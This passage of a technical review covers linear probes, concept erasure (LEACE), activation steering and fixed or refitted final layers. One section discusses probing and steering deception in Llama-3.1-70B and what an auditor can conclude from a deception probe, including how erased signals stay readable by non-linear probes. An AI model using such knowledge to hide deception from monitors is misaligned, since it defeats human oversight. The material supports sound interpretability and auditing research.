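One half of the proof relies on cross-entropy being convex, which makes a linear probe's average loss on a class at least its loss at the class's mean vector. If all classes have the same mean, the probe's output at that mean is a constant guess, so the probe can't do better than the best constant guess. The other half considers two classes with means μ₁ and μ₀, where a share p of the inputs belongs to the first. At the best constant guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). If the means differ, the gradient isn't zero, so some small weights improve on the constant guess.

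With two classes, the LEACE edit is

r(h) = h − [b·(h − μ)]a

where μ is the mean over all inputs and a = μ₁ − μ₀. The vector b is Σ⁻¹a, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, scaled so that b·a = 1. The edit measures the property with b and subtracts it along a. It makes the means equal because r(μ₁) − r(μ₀) = a − (b·a)a = 0, and no other affine edit that does so changes the vectors less in mean squared distance. In the example with cats, a is (1, 0) and b is (1, −1):

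| Text | Original vector | After projecting out the probe | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| Happy | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Both | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) |

After LEACE, a text with a cat has the same vector as one without, and "happy" is as easy to read as before.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties and also tried mean projection, which projects out the differences between class means. The table gives the percentage of words predicted after erasure, with the result of erasing the same number of random directions in brackets.

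| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The newer methods, which removed at most 45 directions, show that BERT uses all three, but most of the damage in the first experiment came from losing other information.

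The LEACE guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the means, and it covers only linear readers. In the XOR example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same mean as (0, 1) and (1, 0), so LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. A single ReLU unit would still make XOR readable, and the later layers of a network contain thousands of such units. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from the vectors that four image models produced for photographs of faces. On new photographs, linear probes for the erased attribute had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small non-linear probes reached 0.86 to 0.90.

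### Erasure and correlated properties

Even precisely erasing one property can make correlated properties harder for a probe to read. In the chest X-rays studied by He and colleagues, 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasing the chest-tube property with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a non-linear probe fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

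The theorem explains why the linear probe became less accurate. Once patients with and without tubes have the same mean vector, any linear score has the same average in both groups, but an accurate score for collapsed lungs would average much higher among patients with tubes. So if a network did worse after such an erasure, it might have been using the collapsed lung rather than the tube.

He and colleagues solve this by making the means equal separately among patients with a collapsed lung and patients without one. This version kept the linear probe's AUROC at 0.865, but a linear probe can still use the diagnosis to guess who has a tube. They prove that this trade-off is unavoidable when having a tube and the diagnosis are associated, because no edit can then equalise the means both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis.

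Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by attaching the correct label to each erased vector and retraining the output layer. If the erasure removed only that property, accuracy should recover. Accuracy rose from 62% to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. With LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recovered about 97% for all three properties. The check is imperfect because a retrained layer can use the label to make up for other losses.

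### Moving activations along a probe direction

Researchers can also change a property instead of removing it, by adding a multiple of a vector to h. This test is more specific, because the output should change to fit the new value, and merely damaging h is unlikely to produce that output.

Othello suits this test because the rules determine which moves are legal on an edited board. Li and colleagues chose a disc and adjusted the activation vector step by step until their non-linear probe gave the opposite colour. They edited several consecutive layers because, when they edited only one, the next layer restored the original colour using information from unedited vectors. For a board with N legal moves, they compared the network's top N moves with the legal ones and counted illegal moves and missing legal ones as errors.

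Nanda and colleagues, whose linear probes could read the board almost perfectly, simply added the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. Each figure below except the last is an average over 1,000 cases:

| Edit | Study | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a colour, giving a board no legal game can reach | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
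| Change a disc's colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Cancel the flipping of a disc on the latest move | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The edits had large effects, and the network's new moves were correct for the new boards. The edits also worked on unreachable boards, which makes it unlikely that they relied on a memorised game.

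Marks and Tegmark made similar edits to language models. Moving activation vectors along a truth direction led the models to treat false statements as true and vice versa. The most effective direction was the difference between the mean vectors of true and false statements, which changed the models' answers more than the weights of a logistic regression did, although both kinds of probe classified new statements about equally well. This fits the difference between a and b in the LEACE formula, where a is the average change in the vectors when the label changes and b is designed to read the label without interference.

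Using the truth of earlier statements may also help a language model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so the truth of an earlier statement helped to predict later tokens. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions.

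### Abnormal activations and unused pathways

A large edit can produce activation vectors that never occur in normal use. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B with differences between the mean vectors of deceptive and honest examples. Edits stronger than those used for the main results made the text less coherent. Even at the strength used for the main results, random directions turned 35% of fabricated answers into honest ones. The directions for fabrication did so in 86% and 97% of cases, so only the excess over 35% is evidence about deception.

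Erasure can have the same problem. *LEACE* also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only the frequency of each token. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should at least match this baseline, so the erasure probably also disrupted later layers in other ways. Random erasure doesn't rule this out, because it removes the same number of directions but doesn't move the vectors the same distance.

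An edit can also work through a pathway that normal inputs never activate. Suppose a probe reads a property from h₁, which is always 0 or 1, and the only later unit that reads h₁ computes max(0, h₁ − 5). The unit is always off, so the network doesn't use h₁. Adding 6 to h₁ turns the unit on and may change the answer, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network uses the property. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by keeping edits within the normal range or by also testing erasure, since setting h₁ to its mean would change nothing here.

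Othello endgames are harder to interpret because the network seems to have a shortcut to the legal moves there. Edits to the network's internal representation of the board still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors over 1,000 cases. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network still uses this representation. But the pathway from it to the moves may still exist while rarely affecting the network's predictions unless someone edits the representation.

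### When detection and control come apart

Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. The best layer for one may be a poor choice for the other. In BERT, *LEACE* found that erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes read it best in earlier layers.

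Luikham found a similar gap for deception. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive, and another language model labelled the answers to the second kind as honest or deceptive. For these answers, a probe on the tokens of the answer had a balanced accuracy of 0.93. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored only 0.53, close to guessing. Yet the most effective steering directions came from that last prompt token. A judge model scored the answers for omitted facts on a scale from 0 to 100:

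| Source of the direction | Score without steering | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an incentive to deceive | 49.7 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Prompts with an instruction to deceive | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 |

The comparison isn't perfectly matched because the probes read layer 35, while the steering changed layers 19 to 32 at every token, not just the token that supplied the direction. One possible explanation is that the last prompt token helps set up the answer before a probe can read the choice to deceive there. The experiment doesn't test this, and it covers only one model.

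The gap may not be specific to deception. Luikham cites a 2026 study by Galeone and colleagues in which the direction that detected whether a model had information about a subject was perpendicular to the direction that triggered refusals. Steering with the detector's weights would therefore be unlikely to change how often the model refuses.

### What an auditor can infer

Suppose an auditor has a probe that detects deceptive answers well. What this shows about the model depends on which interventions the auditor has tried:

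| Result | What the auditor can infer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works, with no intervention | A linear reader can recover the label from this layer on inputs like those tested | The model doesn't use the information |
| Erasure changes behaviour more than matched controls | Later layers need the property or something correlated with it | The erasure also damaged other information |
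| Erasure changes nothing | The tested behaviour doesn't need the linear information at this layer | The model uses a non-linear form, another layer or a copy that later layers restore |
| Moving along the direction produces the predicted answer | The direction can control the behaviour | Normal inputs produce the behaviour in another way |
| Moving along the direction has no effect | This edit doesn't control the behaviour | A different vector, layer or strength would work |

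The evidence that a network uses what a probe reads is strongest when erasing that information impairs the behaviour and a normal-sized edit to it produces the predicted new answer. Both experiments need to be run on ordinary inputs, with random directions as a control. Even then, the result applies only to the layers and inputs tested.

An auditor who only needs a warning signal doesn't need an intervention. A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, as long as the correlation with deception holds on new inputs. The auditor does need an intervention to explain why the model deceived someone, or to claim that removing a direction has made the model safer. A probe's failure after erasure is poor evidence of greater safety, because a linear probe fitted and tested on the same data as LEACE will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 even if a non-linear probe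 can still recover the property. The auditor therefore also needs to test the edited model's behaviour and fit non-linear probes to new data.

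## Training networks with a fixed final layer

Unlike erasure and steering, which alter a trained network, a fixed final layer constrains the network from the start of training, because only the backbone learns. If the network still works as well as usual, training the final layer was unnecessary. Skipping it could save a lot of memory. In *Fix Your Classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) cite a ResNet-50 for an internal Google image collection with over 18,000 classes, where the final layer held more than 60% of the model's weights.

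### A final layer that never learns

Hoffer and colleagues replaced the usual weight matrix W, which has one row per class, with a matrix Q whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. They generated Q from random numbers and never updated it. They also scaled each activation vector to length 1, so the logits became

z = α·Q(h/|h|) + b

Training could still adjust the single number α and the offsets in b. Without α, the network could never be confident, because each dot product lies between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, a vector pointing exactly along the right class's row would give that class a logit of 1 and the others 0, so the right class would get a probability of only about 0.3%. An α of 11.5 raises this to 99%.

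They also proposed a version that uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by it takes only additions and sign changes, and a program can generate it on demand instead of storing it.

The results on image classification were as follows, with the originally reported accuracies for the trained layers:

| Network | Dataset | Trained final layer | Fixed final layer | Share of parameters fixed |
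|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% | 11.8% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.6% |

The table doesn't show how much results vary between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. ShuffleNet, a network for small devices, is the hardest test. Fixing its final layer left about 0.86 million trainable parameters, fewer than the 1.2 million training images, and lowered accuracy by at most half a point.

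On CIFAR-10, the network with the fixed layer made considerably more errors on its training images but did equally well on new ones. Hoffer and colleagues suggest that a network can normally fit a difficult training image by lengthening the image's activation vector, and that scaling the vector to length 1 prevents this.

A language model did worse when its final layer and input table, which together held 89% of its parameters, were fixed instead of trained. The model was a recurrent network with 512-number activation vectors and a vocabulary of about 33,000 words. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, was 74.1 with everything trained and 81.2 with fixed vectors from word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always chooses evenly among 80 words has a perplexity of 80. Fixed random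 orthogonal vectors did poorly.

### Why the backbone can compensate

Suppose ordinary training would have produced the matrix W, and there are no more classes than entries in h. Because the rows of Q are at right angles and have length 1, QQᵀ is the identity matrix, and therefore

Q(QᵀWh) = Wh

If the backbone outputs QᵀWh instead of h, the fixed layer Q produces the same logits that W would have produced from h. This also works if the rows of Q are linearly independent but not orthogonal, with a right inverse of Q in place of Qᵀ.

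A backbone that ends in a linear layer can absorb W through a change to that layer's weights. A ResNet can't do this exactly, because its last activation vector comes after a ReLU and has no negative entries, whereas QᵀWh usually has some. Training must therefore produce a different arrangement of activations that separates the classes. Scaling h to length 1 restricts the activations further. Experiments are needed to determine whether training reaches a solution, since the algebra shows only that one can exist.

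The backbone can't compensate for a fixed final layer if the backbone is frozen. Even a trained backbone can't distinguish two classes that have the same row in Q. The most important case is a network with more classes than entries in h. Suppose h is a single number and the classes are the words "cat", "dog" and "of". A trained final layer might have the weights (1, 1, −2), so that raising h makes both animals more likely. If engineers instead fix the weights at (1, −2, 1), any change to h that raises the logit for "cat" also raises the logit for "of" and lowers the logit for "dog". In general, the logits for K classes lie in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as h has entries. Training W selects that subspace, so a network with a fixed W can't learn which subspace to use.

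This limit doesn't always matter. Hoffer and colleagues also fixed the final layers of ImageNet networks with only 512 or 256 entries for 1,000 classes, and reported the same final accuracy as with a trained layer. An image classifier only has to give the right class the highest logit, which many subspaces allow.

### Neural collapse and the simplex

The fixed weights need not be random, because researchers know what a trained final layer tends to look like. When a classifier keeps training after it classifies every training example correctly, its last representation often becomes very regular, a phenomenon called neural collapse that Papyan, Han and Donoho documented in 2020. The activation vectors of each class converge towards a single point, and these points spread out until they are all equally far apart. Each row of the final layer lines up with the direction from the overall mean to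 its class's point. The network then assigns each input to the class whose point is nearest to the input's activation vector.

The points form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. For K classes, this is a set of K vectors of length 1 in which every pair has inner product −1/(K−1). This is the furthest apart that K equally spaced unit vectors can be. If every pair has inner product c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c, which can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1). With K = 3, the vectors are 120 degrees apart, like the three features in a plane.

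For K = 10, start with the ten vectors that have a single 1 and nine 0s:

1. Subtract 0.1 from every entry, which leaves one 0.9 and nine entries of −0.1.
2. Multiply by √(10/9), or about 1.054, to restore length 1. The entries are now 0.949 and −0.105.
3. For any two vectors, the inner product is 2 × 0.949 × (−0.105) + 8 × 0.105², which is −1/9, or −0.111.

The angle between any two vectors is 96.4 degrees. Each vector's entries sum to zero, so the ten vectors fit into nine dimensions.

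Hoffer and colleagues' orthogonal layer is almost the same as a simplex ETF. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so neither does subtracting the average row of Q from each row. The resulting rows form a simplex ETF. They are slightly shorter than the original rows, but α can make up for the difference.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explain why training arrives at this shape. They treat the last activation vectors as free variables, because a large backbone can produce almost any vectors, and optimise them together with the final layer under weight decay. With equally large classes, they prove that the loss is lowest only at a simplex ETF. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downward in some direction, so methods that can escape such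 points will reach a simplex ETF. Every rotation of a simplex ETF gives the same loss, so engineers can pick one in advance.

### Narrower networks, unequal classes and several fixed layers

Zhu and colleagues fixed the final layer of a ResNet18 as a simplex ETF and reduced the activation vector to one entry per class. This cut memory use by more than 20% without reducing the network's accuracy on new images. Shortening the activation vector also shrinks the layer that produces it, so the combination saves more memory than fixing the final layer alone.

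A fixed layer may even work better than a trained one when some classes are much rarer than others. During ordinary training, each example pulls its class's row towards its activation vector and pushes the other rows away. The row of a class with five examples among thousands gets few pulls and many pushes. Two rare classes get nearly the same pushes, so their rows drift together and may merge. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by fixing the rows as a simplex ETF. Each example's loss then depends only on its own activation vector. The paper proves that, if these vectors are free variables of limited length, the best solution aligns each one with its class's row, however unequal the class sizes are.

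They report significantly better accuracy on several imbalanced datasets, as well as faster training. The theorem covers only the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee that a backbone trained on five examples of a class will recognise new ones.

Liu (2024), in *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, fixed several layers at once. The task was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes, and the table gives the best test accuracy each network reached:

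| Network | Fixed layers | Trainable parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five plain layers | None | 152,586 | 89.58% |
| Five plain layers | Last | 151,306 | 89.44% |
| Five plain layers | Last two | 134,922 | 89.20% |
| Five plain layers | Last three | 118,538 | 88.50% |
| Transformer with three blocks | None | 9,491,978 | 89.80% |
| Transformer with three blocks | Last | 9,486,858 | 90.03% |
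| Transformer with three blocks | Last, and the MLPs in all blocks | 3,195,402 | 89.78% |

The plain network lost about a point of accuracy when three of its layers were fixed and only two were trained. The transformer lost no accuracy even with two-thirds of its parameters fixed, perhaps because its attention layers could still learn. Fashion-MNIST is an easy dataset, so these results may not hold on harder ones.

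### Fine-tuning under a random final layer

All of these networks were trained from scratch. In fine-tuning, the backbone already has useful representations and must rearrange them to suit the fixed layer. O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight datasets. In one condition they trained a new final layer along with the backbone, and in the other they froze the final layer at random weights. The figures are averages over five runs, in per cent.

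| Dataset | Classes | Trained final layer | Frozen random final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 45 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 82.7 | 78.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 74.5 | 66.5 |

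With up to 47 classes, freezing the final layer made little difference to accuracy and sometimes improved it. With 196 and 397 classes, freezing lowered accuracy by 4 and 8 points. CLIP's activation vectors have 768 entries, enough for 397 independent rows, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the drop. A more likely explanation is that a trained layer can move its rows to where CLIP already puts each class, while a random layer forces the backbone to move the classes. On SUN397, a linear probe on the original CLIP backbone reached 66.8% with a fifth of the training data. Fine-tuning the whole backbone under the random layer, with all the data, did no better. A backbone that could adapt to a fixed layer may therefore not do so when data is limited and the starting point is good.

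### Why language models are harder

Hoffer and colleagues fixed their language model's input table and final layer together, so their result can't show which one did the damage. Welch, Mihalcea and Kummerfeld (2020), in *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation*, separated the two. They trained a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, with every valid combination of frozen and trainable tables, random and pretrained vectors, and shared or separate tables for input and output. The pretrained vectors came from other news text. The combinations fell into four groups:

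| What was frozen | Perplexity | Perplexity with rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random output vectors | 218–680 | 360–1,120 |
| Pretrained output vectors | 90.7–121 | 136–202 |
| Random input vectors only | 81.4–82.2 | 142–143 |
| Nothing, or only pretrained input vectors | 59.8–65.3 | 97.1–120 |

Freezing the output vectors always hurt performance, and did so severely when they were random. Freezing pretrained input vectors gave some of the best results. This suggests that much of the performance loss in Hoffer and colleagues' experiment came from freezing the final layer.

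Part of the reason is that many words are related. After "The meeting is on", all seven days of the week are plausible next words. If their output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, an activation vector of length 1 can have a dot product of at most 1/√7, or 0.38, with all seven at once. If the output vectors are similar, with pairwise dot products of 0.8, this maximum rises to 0.91.

Hoffer and colleagues' model has 33,000 word vectors in 512 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. If they are random, almost any direction will have a dot product of about 0.2 with some unrelated word. An output that favors the seven weekdays equally has a dot product of 0.38 with each, so they still stand out, but with thirty equally likely words the figure drops to 0.18 and they would not. The backbone can adjust its output to suppress some of these accidental matches, but not all of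 them in only 512 dimensions. Hoffer and colleagues suspected that an orthogonal layer suits language badly because it ignores how words are related.

A trained output head also encodes how common each token is. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that output vectors encode average token probabilities along a shared direction. But this can't explain Welch and colleagues' results, because their frozen heads kept a trainable offset for each word, which is enough to store its frequency.

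Language modelling also violates the conditions for ordinary neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists these as at most one more class than there are dimensions, equally common classes, and labels without noise. In a language model the classes are tokens, which far outnumber the dimensions and vary widely in frequency, and the same text can continue in many ways. Jiang, Qu and Zhu (2023) show in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* that when classes greatly outnumber dimensions, a more general pattern appears, in which training maximises the smallest margin between any class and the rest. Their theory still describes separating classes, whereas a language model has to spread probability over several plausible tokens.

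### Random targets in machine translation

A random output layer does much better when the task is mainly to pick one word. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Target Embeddings for Continuous-Output Neural Machine Translation*, Tokarchuk and Niculae (2023) trained translation models without a softmax. Each word piece had a fixed vector, and training minimised 1 − cos(v, h), where v is the correct piece's vector and h is the model's output. To translate, the system searched for pieces whose vectors were close to h. The vectors had to stay fixed because training could otherwise reduce the loss to zero by making them all identical.

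The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). For the pretrained vectors, the table gives the better of two search settings.

| Final layer | English–Turkish, 207,000 sentences | Romanian–English, 612,000 sentences | English–German, 9.1 million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with softmax | 12.3 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Fixed, from a trained translation model | 10.4 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
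| Fixed, random | 8.9 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Fixed, mixture of the two | 10.4 | 29.5 | 32.0 |

With the most data, random vectors beat the pretrained ones and came within 1.3 points of the ordinary model. They did especially well on rare words. In the pretrained set, most rare words had almost the same vector as their nearest neighbour, and no backbone can tell apart two classes whose vectors match that closely. Mixing in 10% random noise separated the vectors.

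The fixed and ordinary models also had different loss functions, so the gap between them can't be attributed to freezing alone. There are still two reasons to expect the contrast with Welch and colleagues' results. A source sentence narrows down the next word much more than the preceding words do. BLEU also scores only the words in the system's output, while perplexity depends on the probability assigned to every word in the test text.

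### The softmax bottleneck

Even a trained final layer limits which next-token probabilities a language model can produce. If the rows of a matrix H are the activation vectors h for many different texts, the logits are HWᵀ. The rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most D, the number of entries in h. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. If the matrix of true next-token log-probabilities has rank greater than D + 1, no choice of weights can reproduce it exactly. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

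Godey and Artzi prove that, despite this limit, a model with just two dimensions can give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. For example, if the token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, pointing h at any one of them gives that token the highest logit. With 49,152 tokens, though, the neighbouring logits would be smaller by only about eight billionths of the top one, so h would have to be enormous to separate them. This arrangement also can't split the probability between two tokens on opposite sides of the circle, because any h that treats them equally gives at least as much probability to one of the two tokens halfway between them.

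A trained output head has the same limit, but training can select the patterns that matter most for language, whereas a random fixed head has an arbitrary set. When there are no more classes than dimensions, as in most of the image experiments, the head need not exclude any patterns.

Godey and Artzi argue that the output head also obstructs learning. Training computes a vector g containing an error for each logit, but the backbone receives only Wᵀg, where W is the head's weight matrix. This loses any part of g that is perpendicular to all the columns of W. In GPT-2, Llama 3 and three other model families, the loss removed 95% to 99% of g's length. Godey and Artzi also trained eight models with 2 billion parameters whose heads had ranks from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth as much data.

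Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that a low-rank head restricts the model's predictions as well as its error signal. In a model with 2.3 million parameters, halving the rank of the whole head raised the loss by 0.18, while halving only the rank of the error signal sent to the backbone raised it by 0.06. Murugan also points out that Godey and Artzi's test language, in which each sequence repeats one symbol, provided only about five independent sequences per symbol at the largest vocabulary size. That could explain why models failed to learn it.

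In Murugan's experiments, part of the error doesn't reach the backbone, but ordinary training still uses it to update the output head. Removing it from the head's updates in an even smaller model raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.89, more than any other change tested on that model. A fixed head couldn't use this part of the error. In an image classifier with independent rows and no more classes than dimensions, the whole error reaches the backbone. Adding thousands of tokens that were never the right answer did no damage, so the number of outputs isn't harmful in itself.

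### Frozen input tables

Several recent papers report that language models work well with "frozen embeddings", but most of them freeze only the input table, so their results are not evidence about fixed final layers. The largest test is in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026), which trained five models of about 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Four of them used a fixed 16-bit code for each of the 49,152 tokens instead of a learned vector, repeating the code to fill the 2,048 input entries. These four got 42.3% to 44.5% of answers right on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 47.7% for the model with a learned table. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the gap was only 1 to 2 points. All five models had a trainable output head with about 100 million parameters.

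Smaller studies found no such gap, or even a slight advantage for frozen tables:

- *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) reports an average validation perplexity of 2.36 with fixed codes and 2.44 with a learned table, but mixed results on other tests.
- In Bochkov's *Growing Transformers* (2025), training perplexity was 3.71 and 3.72 with two kinds of frozen table and 3.77 with a trainable one, from single runs.
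- Bochkov's *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) reports 22.3% with a frozen table and 11.4% with a trainable one on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Guessing would score 25%, so this isn't evidence that freezing helps a model reason.

An input table is easier to replace than an output head because the whole network comes after it. The table only has to give each token a distinct vector, and later layers can learn how the tokens are related. At most a scale or offsets can be trained after the output head, so the backbone has to encode those relations in a limited number of dimensions.

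Frozen output heads are much rarer. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) trained tiny language models, with about 2.4 million trainable parameters, between GPT-2's frozen input table and output head, which share weights. It shows that a new backbone can learn to use a pretrained model's head, but not how much better a trainable head would have done. No published study appears to compare frozen and trained output heads in a language model with billions of parameters. For such models, the case against fixing the head rests on Welch and colleagues' results with small recurrent networks and on the theory.

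### Why a fixed layer isn't exchangeable

Hoffer and colleagues call the final layer's parameters "completely redundant". Training them is unnecessary, at least for image classifiers, but their values matter once the backbone has learned to work with them. Swapping two rows of Q in a finished network will make it confuse the two corresponding classes, although a network trained with those rows swapped from the start would have been just as accurate as the original.

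O'Brien and colleagues also attached each random final layer to different layers of the original CLIP backbone, which had never been trained with it. On SUN397, the best layer gave an accuracy of 0.3%, about the same as guessing, compared with 66.5% for the backbone fine-tuned with that final layer. On EuroSAT, the accuracies were 14.8% and 98.4%.

Final layers trained during fine-tuning did better than random ones on the original backbone, with 65.3% on SUN397 and 65.5% on EuroSAT, but only 24.3% on SVHN. They had probably adapted to directions that CLIP already used, which a random layer could match only by chance. Researchers have therefore tried giving several networks the same fixed classifier from the start, to make their representations compatible. By contrast, when a new final layer is fitted to a finished backbone, only the layer can adapt, so the backbone's ability to adapt to a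 fixed layer doesn't help.

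## Refitting the final layer of a trained network

Engineers can fit a new final layer to a trained backbone by running a logistic regression on saved activation vectors. This takes so little compute that Kirichenko and colleagues fitted one to 1.2 million images in minutes on a single GPU. Because the backbone stays the same, any change in accuracy comes from the new final layer.

### Linear evaluation of frozen backbones

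Researchers often compare pretrained networks by freezing each one, fitting a linear layer to its output for a labelled task, and measuring accuracy on new inputs. They call this linear evaluation. The main alternative is full fine-tuning, which also updates the pretrained weights.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared refitting only the final linear layer with fine-tuning the whole network. They used ten image benchmarks and strong pretrained networks such as CLIP. On images similar to the fitting data, refitting the linear layer averaged 83% accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 85%. After a distribution shift, such as from photographs to sketches, refitting the linear layer was more accurate, at 66% compared with 59%.

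A linear layer needs one activation vector per input, but many backbones produce a separate vector for each part of an image or recording, so these vectors must be combined. Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, tested how much the method of combining them matters for models pretrained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. These models typically produce a vector for each electrode and time window, and the simplest readout averages them all. Fu and colleagues also tried fixed summaries that keep more detail, such as a separate average for each electrode, and attention-based readouts, which learn how much weight to give each vector.

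The table gives results for two of their five models on two tasks. The first task was to recognise which movement a person was imagining, and the second used a brain response to seeing faces. The scores are balanced accuracy for the first and AUROC for the second, both in per cent.

| Readout | CBraMod, movement | REVE, movement | CBraMod, faces | REVE, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, plain average | 50.4 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 70.9 |
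| Last layer, attention over all vectors | 56.6 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Last layer, attention within each electrode | 71.3 | 77.1 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| Last layer, best fixed summary | 76.1 | 77.0 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| Best layer, same summary | 76.2 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 80.8 |

With the plain average, CBraMod's last layer seemed to contain almost nothing about imagined movements. A better summary of the layer raised its score by about 26 points and moved it from last to second among the five models. Keeping the electrodes separate helped more than attention did. Imagined left-hand and right-hand movements mainly affect opposite sides of the head, so averaging over all electrodes probably removes most of the difference between them.

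The many extra inputs that some of these summaries give the probe don't explain the gain, because CBraMod still scored 70.3% on movements when Fu and colleagues compressed the better summary to 200 numbers. The researchers always tested the probe on people whose recordings it had not been fitted to. A better summary improved the last layer's results in all 15 combinations of five models and three tasks, and choosing an earlier layer then added a clear gain in 12. On a fourth task, recognising emotions, a better summary clearly helped only two models, and no model clearly gained from an earlier layer.

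Adapting CBraMod to the face task with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, raised the last layer's AUROC from 68.8% to 79.6%, slightly above the best frozen layer. Earlier layers no longer outperformed the last one, so the last layer's remaining weakness was specific to the frozen backbone. This test covered only one model and one dataset, and LoRA changes less of the network than full fine-tuning.

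### Fitting the final layer before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually starts with random weights in the final layer, because the new task has its own labels. Kumar and colleagues explain how this can damage a good backbone. They study a network f(x) = v·(Bx), where the matrix B is a pretrained linear backbone and v is the new final layer. For a training input x with correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

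2(v·(Bx) − y) v xᵀ

If u is perpendicular to every training input, multiplying this matrix by u gives zero. Training therefore changes the features of inputs like those in the training data but leaves Bu unchanged. The final layer adapts to the changed features and may no longer work well with the unchanged ones.

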